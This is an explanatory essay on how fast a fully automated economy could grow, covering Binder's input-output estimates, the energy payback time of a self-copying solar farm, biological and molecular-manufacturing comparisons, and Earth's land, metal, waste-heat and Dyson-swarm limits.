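Shorter-lived equipment makes sense when the economy is growing fast. If the economy doubles every year, it will have grown a billionfold by the time a machine built to last 30 years wears out, and the machine's output will by then be negligible in comparison. A machine that used half as much steel and wore out sooner would be a better investment.

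Older production methods could also speed up copying, for a similar reason. Between 1947 and 2017, American industry replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed to make each ton of steel. If labour were free, the 1947 economy could have copied itself more than twice as fast as the 2017 economy. A 1947 mill with fifty workers might be the better choice once robots cost about 8% of a human wage.

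The evidence gets weaker further down the table. A factory without people almost certainly needs no offices or payroll department. But the limits on how flimsy equipment can be are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. The estimate of how far industry would replace machines with labour comes from small changes in wages, but is applied to a fall of more than 90%. Only 97 of the 398 industries make goods similar enough to compare across the decades. Using old methods only for goods that can be compared in tons or kilowatt-hours, and removing what human workers need, gives a rate of 1.12 a year. It seems reasonable to treat about 1 a year as well supported and 2 a year as speculative.

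An engineer commenting on this work suggested also making the machines smaller. Many industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and he calculated that a machine shop built on that scale could copy itself in about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't scale this way, and small factories would eventually have to build large ones.

### Why the first doubling is slow

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy doesn't.

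| Industry | Share of output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | about zero | 1.4% |

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled the change from today's mix of industries to the fastest-growing one. He grouped the economy into 71 industries and had a computer choose, at each moment, how much each should produce and where to invest. No industry could produce more than its equipment allowed, and people had to consume at least as much as they do today. Over a long enough period, the best strategy hardly depends on whether the planner ultimately wants electricity or shoes, because in either case it is best to build up the fastest-growing mix first and switch to the desired product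 near the end.

In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. The United States makes so little of them that shifting a small part of the economy's resources to these industries raises their output a lot. Energy is the slowest of the important industries to expand. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare capacity elsewhere to redirect towards it, and power stations need a lot of capital for each unit of output. New power stations also compete with new machine factories for scarce machinery.

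| Plants run around the clock | Energy output doubles after | Energy output quadruples after |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above today's consumption reinvested, no construction delay | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| At most 50% of GDP invested, half-year delay | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| At most 30% of GDP invested, half-year delay | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| At most 30% of GDP invested, one-year delay | 6.7 years | more than 10 years |

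In the second row, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next only 2.3. By then the economy has built the machine factories and steel mills it lacked at the start, and its mix of industries is close to the fastest-growing one. In the two-industry example, this corresponds to moving from equal amounts of energy and machines towards the two-to-nine mix.

Investing more than about 70% of GDP doesn't speed this up, because the industries that make machinery can't use the money any faster. The country has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but most of it is housing or is in use, and dismantling and recycling the rest would save a few months at most.

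Starting small would not delay growth by much. In a simpler model, Binder supposed that investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate robot economy that reinvested everything it made. With 13% of GDP, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, total output doubled in about five years. With 0.1% of GDP, it took about twelve. The delay is short because cutting the investment 130-fold requires only about seven extra doublings of the robot economy, which take several years.

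In the model, the number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years and to hundreds of millions in eight. Binder compares this with an Epoch AI study of robot part supply, which found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand rose sharply.

The four-year estimate is still optimistic in some respects. The calculation assumes that investors know the whole future and never build the wrong factory. Real investors would have to guess which shortages were coming, and some would wait to see whether the robots worked. The estimate also starts when machines can do every industrial job and allows no time for firms to learn how to use them. But Binder expects firms to build much of the necessary equipment before full automation, which would shorten the transition.

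### Jobs that machines can't do

The calculation depends most on the assumption of full automation. Input-output tables also assume that each industry uses inputs in fixed proportions, so more of one input can't make up for a lack of another. In the terms of the weak-links models, the elasticity of substitution is zero. A single essential job that only people could do would therefore eventually limit growth. This applies only to work that helps produce more machines and energy, such as mining, construction, machining, assembly and transport.

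Binder expects people replaced by machines to move into any jobs that still needed people. He calculates that if one task in twenty still needed them, production could grow 20-fold, a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. He thinks AI would have learned the remaining tasks by then, which is plausible, but input-output tables can't support a forecast about technology.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because we can use the tables to estimate what would happen if machines did all industrial work, but not when machines will be able to do it.

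### Dollars in place of tons

Ideally, the matrices would contain tons of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, but the government records dollars. This doesn't affect von Neumann's method if a dollar of each product always buys the same physical thing, because changing the units doesn't change the eigenvalue. It distorts the estimate when one industry makes many different things or when its prices include large profits. Ireland's apparent growth rate, for example, is 1.14 a year because multinational companies report profits there that they earned with factories elsewhere. Binder left Ireland out of his average.

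The equipment data are also coarser than the tables of purchases. The government reports capital for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder had to assume that every detailed industry within a broad one needs the same capital per dollar of output. A machine-tool maker might need much more than the average machinery firm, and machinery is the industry that has to grow most.

Grouping industries together doesn't seem to exaggerate growth overall. With 71 industries instead of 398, the growth rate for plants running around the clock falls from 0.79 to 0.71. But even the detailed tables group different products together, so this test can't detect a shortage of one particular product within a group.

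### Computer chips

Advanced chips are the most likely example of a shortage that the model might not capture. One reader of Binder's first estimates suggested that production of cutting-edge chips might be difficult to double every year with current technology, and might be the main limit on growth. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by being larger. He admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that there might be a shortage the model didn't show.

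Other readers disagreed about how far money could help. One doubted that spending could quickly expand such a complicated industry, and thought the shortage might appear at the fourth doubling even if it didn't at the first. Another pointed out that the hard part is the lithography equipment that prints the smallest features on the most advanced chips. Factories could expand production of less advanced chips much more easily.

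Binder is right that chips cost little compared with everything else in his model, but that doesn't mean their supply can grow quickly. If only one kind of machine can make the chips and its suppliers need years to expand, chip prices will rise but output won't increase much. How much this would slow growth depends on whether robots can run on older chips, and neither side offered evidence on that.

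### Who would buy it all

Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, but an economy growing at the maximum rate would make almost nothing for people to consume. One reader of Binder's work asked who would buy a car every other day.

Ordinary demand is probably enough to sustain the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings, not counting new products. Reinvesting only half of output would still let both production and consumption double every 20 months.

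Consumer demand could justify perhaps a tenfold or hundredfold expansion, but a billionfold one, which takes thirty doublings, needs someone with a much more unusual purpose. Other readers suggested that the owners might keep expanding their factories for an arms race, or to remake the world according to a religion or ideology. The first reader accepted that this was possible but objected, rightly it seems, that it is a very particular kind of future, whereas people usually present explosive growth as the normal result of cheap robots.

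### Metals, oil and how far the tables reach

Growth on this scale would use up the best mineral deposits, but for metals this would slow growth only slightly at first. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy ten times larger would need roughly ten times as much in total. Miners would then be digging ore that is about 0.15% copper, which takes a little over three times as much equipment per ton of metal. Binder calculates that even a tenfold rise in the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower growth only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year.

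Beyond that point copper could become much harder to get. At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium is far more plentiful and can replace copper in most wiring and motors, though it makes them somewhat bulkier. Iron, which matters most for a growing industry, isn't scarce at any scale Binder considers.

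Oil is the main constraint. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. Quadrupling it would use up most of the rest, and a fivefold increase would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than the recoverable oil left. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

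The growth rate of 0.79 a year, which assumes today's mix of fuels, can't continue for more than about two doublings. An economy that switched to electricity would need more capital for each unit of energy. Assuming plants run around the clock and energy costs what is expected for 2030, Binder finds growth of 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. At 2023 costs, the solar figure is 0.37. One reader objected that four hours of storage isn't enough to get through a night, and Binder agreed. An economy with a reliable solar grid would therefore grow more slowly still, unless industry shut down after dark.

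Better production methods don't remove this limit. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models an economy without the offices and services that human workers need. With today's fuels, it grows at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year, doubling about every 7 months. With today's solar panels, the rate is only 0.48, and doubling takes 17 months. Lighter panels designed for rapid copying could raise the solar rate considerably, but no industry built on such panels exists yet to measure.

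Input-output tables therefore directly support about two of the thirty doublings in a billionfold increase. They can reasonably support three or four if solar power replaces oil and aluminium replaces copper. At the slower solar rate, and allowing for Binder's transition times, energy production might reach 16 times its present level (four doublings) roughly seven to twelve years after full automation, depending on how much people consumed. The other 26 doublings would need machines and power sources that no statistical office has recorded.

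## How fast energy supply could double on Earth, and where it stops

Input-output tables describe only equipment that industry has already built, and Binder expects AI to make much of it obsolete within a few doublings. He instead bases his limit of one doubling every 16 days on a hypothetical solar power system designed for rapid copying and built by robots. At that pace, solar panels would cover all of Earth's land in a little over four months, and energy production would reach about 300 times today's level.

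### Why payback time limits growth

Mining, refining, shaping and installing the materials for a power plant uses energy. The plant's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce that much energy. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ, 10<sup>6</sup> joules) to make and produces 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days.

Suppose a power system produces *P* watts and each new watt of capacity takes *c* joules to build. If all the output goes into building more capacity, then

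d*P*/d*t* = *P*/*c*

and the growth rate is 1/*c*. A joule per watt is a second, so *c* is simply the payback time. With a payback time of ten days, the system can grow by at most 10% a day, which means doubling every 6.9 days. Any energy that goes to homes, computers or other industries slows it down. Greater efficiency can let the rest of the economy outpace its energy supply for a while, but an economy that keeps making the same goods in the same way can't do so for long.

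Binder calculates from the American tables that electricity from large solar farms has a payback time of about 1.6 years, much longer than for any other industry he lists. The machine-tool industry needs only a month to make all the machine tools that went into building it, directly or through its suppliers, and steelmakers need less than three weeks to do the same with steel.

Using less energy to make each kilogram of material would help only a little. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio, so Binder focuses on using less material.

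### A solar farm that copies itself

Most of a modern solar panel's mass protects it outdoors for 25 years, whereas Binder's panel has to last only one year. It is a plastic sheet less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, much like the film farmers lay over soil, and robots would unroll it across the ground and staple it down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a thickness of half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures near-infrared, an arrangement called a tandem cell. A square metre of the panel weighs about 100 grams, and the plastic accounts for roughly half of the energy needed to make the panel.

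That energy is 4.08 MJ per square metre. At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A panel that converts 25% of it and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring delivers 200 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 40 watts per square metre. Dividing 4.08 million joules by 40 watts gives 102,000 seconds, so the panel generates that much energy in 1.2 days.

Factories need power at night and often far from the sunniest land. In the design, copper cables carry current from each hectare of panels to a converter, which raises the voltage for a long-distance line. Carrying one kilowatt over 1,000 km takes about 3 kg of aluminium wire and 13 kg of steel towers. The line takes about 0.44 MJ of energy per watt to build, more than four times as much as the panel.

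Binder chooses iron-air batteries for storage. They charge by turning an iron compound into metal and discharge by letting the metal rust. They waste almost half of the energy put into them, compared with 10% to 15% for lithium-ion batteries, but their main ingredient is iron ore, which costs almost nothing, so they take far less energy to build. His figures imply storage for about twelve hours of average output, which would cover a night but not a week of cloud. The four-hour batteries in his input-output calculation would not cover a night.

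| Part of the system, with storage and a 1,000 km line | Energy to build, per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and long-distance line | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Storage | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Whole system | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

The panels account for more time here than the 1.2 days calculated above because the farm needs extra panels to make up for losses in the batteries and the line.

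The distance between the panels and the factories affects the payback time more than any detail of the panel. If factories stood beside the panels and worked only in daylight, the payback time would be 1.7 days. With storage and a 3,000 km line, it would be 28 days. Storage saves energy on long routes because without it the line would have to carry the whole day's output around noon. Losses rise with the square of the current, so the line would then need about 2.5 times as much aluminium.

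Nuclear and fossil fuel plants could in principle generate the energy used to build them about as quickly. Binder sets them aside because reactors are large and slow to build, while fossil fuels run out and heat the climate.

### Delays and the energy cost of factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling every 7.2 days if materials became power stations instantly, but some of the energy is used days before the panels produce anything. Refining copper takes about a week, an aluminium smelter takes about a day, and a field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. As in his input-output calculation, Binder gives more weight to energy used early, because it could have gone into capacity that was already growing. The average delay in the design is only 2.4 days, since copper and other slow materials account for little of the energy. This delay lengthens the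 doubling time to about nine days.

Building factories also takes energy, and rapid growth greatly increases the amount needed per unit of output. For example, an aluminium smelting cell that lasts one year takes about 2.6 million MJ to build. In that year it makes 810 tonnes of metal, which takes 62 million MJ to produce. After 16 days, production has used as much energy as building the cell did. Spread over the full year's output, building the cell adds about 4% to the energy needed to make aluminium. But if industry doubles every 13 days, the average cell is only 19 days old, so building cells adds more than 80%.

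Binder made this estimate for 36 processes. With payback time measured in days, his results for the 1,000 km system with storage reduce to

1/*g* = 10.4 + 154*g*

The first term is the energy that goes into the power system. The second is the energy that goes into the factories, and it increases with *g* because faster growth means younger factories. The solution is *g* = 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Adding delays in both the power system and the factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days.

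| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to build the power system | 7 days |
| The same, with delays in processing materials | 9 days |
| Energy to build the power system and its factories | 13 days |
| The same, with all production delays | 16 days |
| Factories that need as much equipment as today's, without delays | 32 days |

These figures assume that factories stand next to one another. When Binder added delays of up to twelve days for transport and waiting at every step of the supply chain, the four designs he considered still doubled in ten days to a month.

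The construction times look like the boldest assumption. He allows two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for the hottest furnaces, whereas most factories today take one to two years. But longer construction times would change the result less than one might expect. The same method would give a doubling time of about a month if every plant took six months to build, and about seven weeks if every plant took a year. When growth is slower, spending energy early gives up less later growth, which partly offsets the longer wait.

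### What the sixteen days leave out

The main problem is that the calculation counts only energy. A solar farm also needs machine tools, trucks, robots and computer chips, and making these might take much longer than supplying the energy to make them. In Binder's input-output model, making all energy free raised the growth rate of an automated economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which is a doubling every five and a half months. With today's solar panels, the same economy would double every 17 months, so cheap, light panels would be a large improvement. But industry would not double in 16 days unless engineers also redesigned nearly everything else for rapid copying.

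Binder thinks mining and smelting could speed up enough. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. No one has made a comparable estimate for a chip factory.

Several parts of the design are also unproven. Perovskite tandem cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but industry doesn't yet make them at scale, and Binder's would have to survive a year outdoors behind very thin plastic. The battery depends on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 in a year. If it fails, simpler catalysts would reduce the battery's efficiency only from 55% to 50%.

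Panel lifetime also matters less when growth is fast. If the supply doubles every 16 days, only about 2% of the panels are more than three months old, so panels that failed after three months would hardly slow growth. If other industries limited the doubling time to five and a half months, the average panel would be eight months old and early failures would slow growth much more.

The AI model Claude helped design the power system and estimated the size and construction time of its factories. Binder checked the sizes against the American tables. Most of the proposed plants need between a sixth of the equipment that the corresponding industry uses today and about the same amount. The trucks need only a nineteenth, because he assumes they run day and night. Replacing all the proposed plants with today's equipment raises the doubling time from 16 days to the 32 days shown in the table. An error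 in the factory designs could therefore plausibly double the answer, but it would be hard to reach several years by changing the energy figures alone.

### What living things show

Living things copy themselves using sunlight and common materials, and many do it faster than Binder's solar farm. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle call biology perhaps the most obvious proof that molecular-scale copying is possible.

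| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it shows a self-copying system can have |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium | Under 10 minutes | Complete chemical machinery |
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | About 2 hours | Its own solar power |
| Duckweed | 1 to 2 days | A visible, flat solar collector |
| Fruit flies | Several days | A brain, senses and moving limbs |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | A stronger body and more flexible behaviour |

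The bacterium doubles fastest but is the weakest comparison. It grows this fast in a rich broth, like a factory that receives finished parts and free power. One cell doubling every ten minutes could become a billion in five hours. But a billion bacteria fit in about a millilitre of broth, and growth stops when the food runs out.

Algae and duckweed are closer to a solar industry because they capture their own energy and build themselves from water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. The smallest duckweed, *Wolffia*, is a rootless floating plant the size of a pinhead that can double in as little as a day (Salk Institute, 2021). Binder's panel alone, without a power line, storage or factories, could recover the energy used to make it fast enough to double in about 20 hours. The two doubling times are similar partly by luck, but *Wolffia* does confirm that a thin solar collector can, within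 days, capture as much energy as it took to build.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that fruit flies have brains, digestion and limbs, yet double their total mass in less than a week. But flies eat sugars and proteins that plants and yeast have already made, so a fairer comparison would include the time it took to grow the fruit.

Forethought treats rats as the more cautious guide because flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy. It adds that the machines, unlike any animal, would at some point have to stop copying themselves and start making other things, guided by either built-in instincts or instructions from AI.

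An organism also makes only a narrow range of products. A rat can't smelt aluminium, and algae can't generate electricity for a factory or send it 1,000 km. The long-distance line and other electrical equipment account for most of the solar farm's payback time, and living things need none of it because they use energy where they capture it.

On the other hand, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that evolution can't produce something that requires a short-term loss before it becomes useful, whereas engineers can, as when they plan a steel mill. Predators, disease and lack of food also hold back animals in ways that wouldn't affect machines. These are good reasons not to treat the six weeks a rat population takes to double as a minimum for machines.

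### Building with single molecules

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would combine the speed of living cells with the materials of industry. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he described molecular assemblers, which would build objects by placing reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. This is known as atomically precise manufacturing. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought such devices were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum 2003) introduces the letters the two men exchanged in a chemistry magazine.

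Smalley argued that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around the reaction, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes work without them, as do the ribosomes that build proteins in cells. The atoms in a reacting molecule are already attached to their neighbours, so a machine only has to bring the molecules together in the right position.

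Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes work only in water and that life therefore can't make steel, copper, aluminium or silicon crystals. An assembler that worked without water would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would carry molecules to positioning devices, which would prevent unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley's last objection was that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the list of reliable reactions must be very short.

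Drexler is clearly right about the fingers, since cells build complicated molecules without them. Smalley's question about the range of reactions is much harder to dismiss, and neither man could point to an experiment that settled it. A National Research Council committee considered the subject in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the American government's nanotechnology programme. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee described the theoretical studies as "visionary engineering analysis" and suggested experiments to test the main principles. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, welcomed the result as better than earlier reports from Washington.

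If assemblers did work, factories could run much faster. Drexler argues that parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery produces a million times as much. Factories would then add almost nothing to the payback time. But the machines would still need to collect sunlight over a large area, and making their products would take at least the energy stored in the products' chemical bonds.

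Binder concludes that nanotechnology storing power overnight and sending it across a country would still take weeks to double, because its batteries and wires would obey the same physics. This seems somewhat too pessimistic given his own numbers. He puts the thermodynamic minimum payback time for a 1,000 km system with storage at 3.4 days, which would allow a doubling in less than four days if factories took almost no energy to build and delays were short. Machines that used power where they captured it could double even faster, though he says only that doubling times of several days can't be ruled out.

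Faster copying would change little on Earth. Shortening the doubling time from 16 days to four would cover the land with panels about three months sooner, but growth would stop at the same limit.

### Running out of land and metal

Asimov Press's *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* estimates that all solar panels, crops, forests, grazing land and ocean plankton together capture only about 0.5% of the sunlight that Earth's surface absorbs.

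Even so, the land would fill up quickly. At 40 watts per square metre, panels on all 149 million square kilometres would produce about 6,000 TW, or 6 petawatts (PW, 10<sup>15</sup> watts). That would leave no room for farms, forests or cities, and it assumes that even Siberia and Antarctica are as sunny as a good solar site. Panels on a tenth of the land would produce about 600 TW, which is thirty times present use, or about five doublings. Covering all the oceans with floating panels as well as all the land would raise the limit to about 20,000 TW, a thousand times present use.

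MacAskill and Moorhouse write that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans would be enough to raise energy use a hundredfold. Their figure is based on the sunlight that falls on the water, not the power that panels could deliver. With Binder's panels, the same increase would need about 50 million square kilometres, a seventh of the oceans or a third of the land.

Some materials would run short much earlier. The table compares the amounts in Binder's design with known reserves, which are deposits worth mining now.

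| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 500 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite, would last for fewer than two doublings of present energy use. Iodine can also be extracted from seawater at a higher cost. Binder thinks a perovskite without caesium should be possible, but he doesn't include one in the design.

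By his own figures, known copper deposits would run out when panels covered little more than a quarter of the land. Covering all of it would take about 5,300 million tonnes, and known deposits contain about 1,500 million, including those that aren't yet worth mining. He nevertheless writes that copper would become a problem only after panels covered most of the land. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a larger total of about 6,600 million tonnes, which would be enough but includes estimates of undiscovered deposits.

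They also suggest extracting copper from ordinary rock. Binder's system would take 10 days to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If extracting copper from rock took 100 times as much energy as mining it does now, the copper alone would lengthen that time to nearly 50 days. If it took 1,000 times as much, the system would need more than a year, so aluminium cables and converters would make more sense.

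Once the system covered all the land, the whole of it would need replacing every year because the panels are so short-lived. This would take only about 3% of its energy output, but recycling would be hard to avoid. The system would contain about 22 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in its plastic, and replacing that every year from coal, oil and gas would use up their known reserves in about 45 years.

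The total sunlight reaching Earth is above all these limits, at about 8,650 times present energy use based on Nachtrieb and Smith's figures. No system on the ground could collect it all, because clouds and air reflect or absorb much of it first.

### Waste heat

Fusion and fission could supply more power than sunlight without taking up much land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to warm up to radiate more.

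Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming from the balance between incoming and outgoing energy. Absorbed sunlight is *S*(1 − *A*)/4 per square metre of Earth's surface, where *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and *A* is the fraction that Earth reflects, about 0.3. The result is 238 watts. Outgoing radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so if human activity adds *Q* watts per square metre, the surface warms by

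Δ*T* = *T*<sub>0</sub>[(1 + *Q*/238)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

where *T*<sub>0</sub> is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin (K), or 15 °C. A change of one kelvin is the same as a change of one degree Celsius.

Present energy use adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet. A hundredfold increase would bring *Q* to about 4 watts per square metre, which is 1.6% of absorbed sunlight. Since the fourth root of 1.016 is about 1.004, the temperature would rise by about 0.4% of 288 K, or 1.2 K.

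| Energy use compared with today | Added heat (watts per square metre) | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 K |
| 100 | 4 | 1.2 K |
| 520 | 20 | 6 K |
| 1,000 | 39 | 11 K |
| 4,400 | 170 | 42 K |
| 11,000 | 430 | 85 K |

The 100-fold case adds more heat than today's man-made greenhouse effect, which Balbi and Lingam put at 2.7 watts per square metre. They cite one study in which rapid warming of about 6 K could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and another in which 12 K would make large regions uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At around 42 K, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that Earth would begin to lose its oceans to space.

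The real temperatures would probably be higher, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice that exposes darker ground. Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with climate simulations of waste heat in the continental United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

People could try to offset the waste heat by reflecting more sunlight, but for a thousandfold increase in energy use, Earth would have to absorb about a sixth less sunlight than it does now, which would be hard on crops and forests. Staying close to the present climate would mean limiting fusion and fission to well under a hundred times today's energy use, which is fewer than seven doublings.

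Solar power is different because sunlight heats Earth whether or not panels capture it. A panel turns some of the light into electricity, which becomes heat later and perhaps somewhere else. The total heat rises only if the panel absorbs light that the ground would have reflected.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black solar panels over a surface that reflects 30% of sunlight would add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power, compared with one watt for fusion. They assume that the panels turn all the light they absorb into power, and acknowledge that real panels would add more heat. Binder's panels deliver 40 watts of power from every 200 watts of sunlight. If they were completely black and covered ground that reflected 30%, they would absorb an extra 60 watts to deliver those 40, adding 1.5 watts of heat per watt of power, which is more than fusion adds. If they reflected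 as much light as the ground beneath them, they would add no heat.

At 6,000 TW, fusion would warm the planet by about 3.5 K. Solar panels over all the land would warm it by between zero and about 5 K, depending on how dark they were compared with the ground. For solar power to warm the planet less than fusion, designers would have to make the panels reflect the wavelengths they can't use, or put them on surfaces that are already dark, such as the sea.

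### How soon the limits would arrive

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when steadily growing energy use would reach each limit.

| Growth of energy use per year | Use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C | Fusion exhausts the deuterium in the oceans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 910 years | 1,000 years | 1,930 years |
| 3% | 300 years | 330 years | 680 years |
| 15% | 61 years | 67 years | 147 years |

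They call the second limit the Kelvin limit and put it at about 22,000 times present energy use, twice what the formula above gives. Their figure implies that Earth starts at about −18 °C, its temperature as seen from space, instead of the 15 °C at the surface. The mistake makes little difference to the dates, because one doubling at 15% a year takes less than five years. The choice of 100 °C matters more, since the planet would be uninhabitable long before water boiled.

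The last column shows that the supply of fuel matters little. At 15% growth, Earth would reach boiling point 80 years before the deuterium ran out. In their simulation, solar panels cover Earth's surface by about 2100 and fusion continues until the deuterium runs out around 2200, so the simulated economy keeps using fuel well past the Kelvin limit.

An economy that ran on solar panels would run out of land first, and in that case the different estimates of how fast energy supply could double give quite similar practical results.

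| Doubling time | Basis | Time to reach 6,000 TW |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days | Energy is the only limit | 4 months |
| 5.5 months | Energy is free, but other industries use present methods | 4 years |
| 17 months | Today's solar panels, full automation | 12 years |

These times leave out the slow first doublings, while industry changes its mix of products, which could add several years. Including those years, an automated economy that reinvested everything would reach the limit of Earth's land in roughly one or two decades, even with today's solar panels, provided it could find the materials. A billionfold increase would still require about 22 more doublings, which neither better panels nor fusion could provide on Earth.

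## Energy collected in space: the route to a billion

A billionfold increase in energy production takes about 30 doublings. Even if people captured all the sunlight that reaches Earth, 17 of those doublings would have to happen off the planet. If solar panels covered only the land, about 22 would.

### Dyson's swarm

The idea of collecting most of a star's light dates from 1960, when the physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, suggested a way to look for aliens. He reasoned that any civilisation astronomers could find would probably be millions of years old. An industry that grows by 1% a year expands a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, so he expected such a civilisation to have long since come to use nearly all of its star's light. That light would end up as waste heat, which telescopes could detect as infrared radiation.

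To show that this wasn't absurd, he calculated what our own solar system could supply. Jupiter's mass, spread around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough for living space and machinery. Taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years.

Dyson called this layer a shell, but he soon explained that he meant a loose swarm of objects, each in its own orbit. Many readers had pictured a solid ball around the Sun, which no known material could form. According to a reader's note on Dyson's paper, the Sun's gravity would squeeze a rigid shell at Earth's distance with more than twenty times the pressure that chemical bonds can withstand. The Sun's pull on the different parts of the shell would also cancel out, so nothing would hold it in place, and a small push could eventually send it into the Sun. A Dyson swarm can also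 grow one collector at a time, and each can start producing power before the next is built.

### The area and mass of a billionfold system

A billionfold increase would bring energy production to 2×10<sup>22</sup> watts. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts. If it converts 25% of this, it delivers 340 watts, so the area needed is

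2×10<sup>22</sup> W ÷ 340 W/m² ≈ 6×10<sup>19</sup> m²

This is about 115,000 times Earth's entire surface, but it would block only one part in 4,800 of the Sun's light.

Binder's thin plastic panel weighs 0.1 kg per square metre. At that weight, the collectors would total 6×10<sup>18</sup> kg, or 0.6% of the mass of Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt. In space, without night, clouds or dust, such a panel would deliver more than eight times as much power as on the ground. It would produce the energy used to make it in a little over three hours, though moving it into place would take more energy.

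This mass is too low for a working system because it leaves out the frames that keep the collectors flat and facing the Sun, the power transmission equipment, the radiators that get rid of heat, and the factories that make everything. It comes to only 0.3 grams per watt. Freitas and Merkle describe a plan from a working group on automation that used 2 grams per watt for solar cells alone. An early NASA and Boeing concept for a satellite that would beam power to Earth came to about 10 grams per watt. Multiplying the mass by 100 gives 29 grams per watt, a cautious allowance.

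| Mass per square metre | Total mass | Share of Ceres | Share of the whole asteroid belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 6×10<sup>18</sup> kg | 0.6% | 0.25% |
| 1 kg | 6×10<sup>19</sup> kg | 6% | 2.5% |
| 10 kg | 6×10<sup>20</sup> kg | 63% | 25% |

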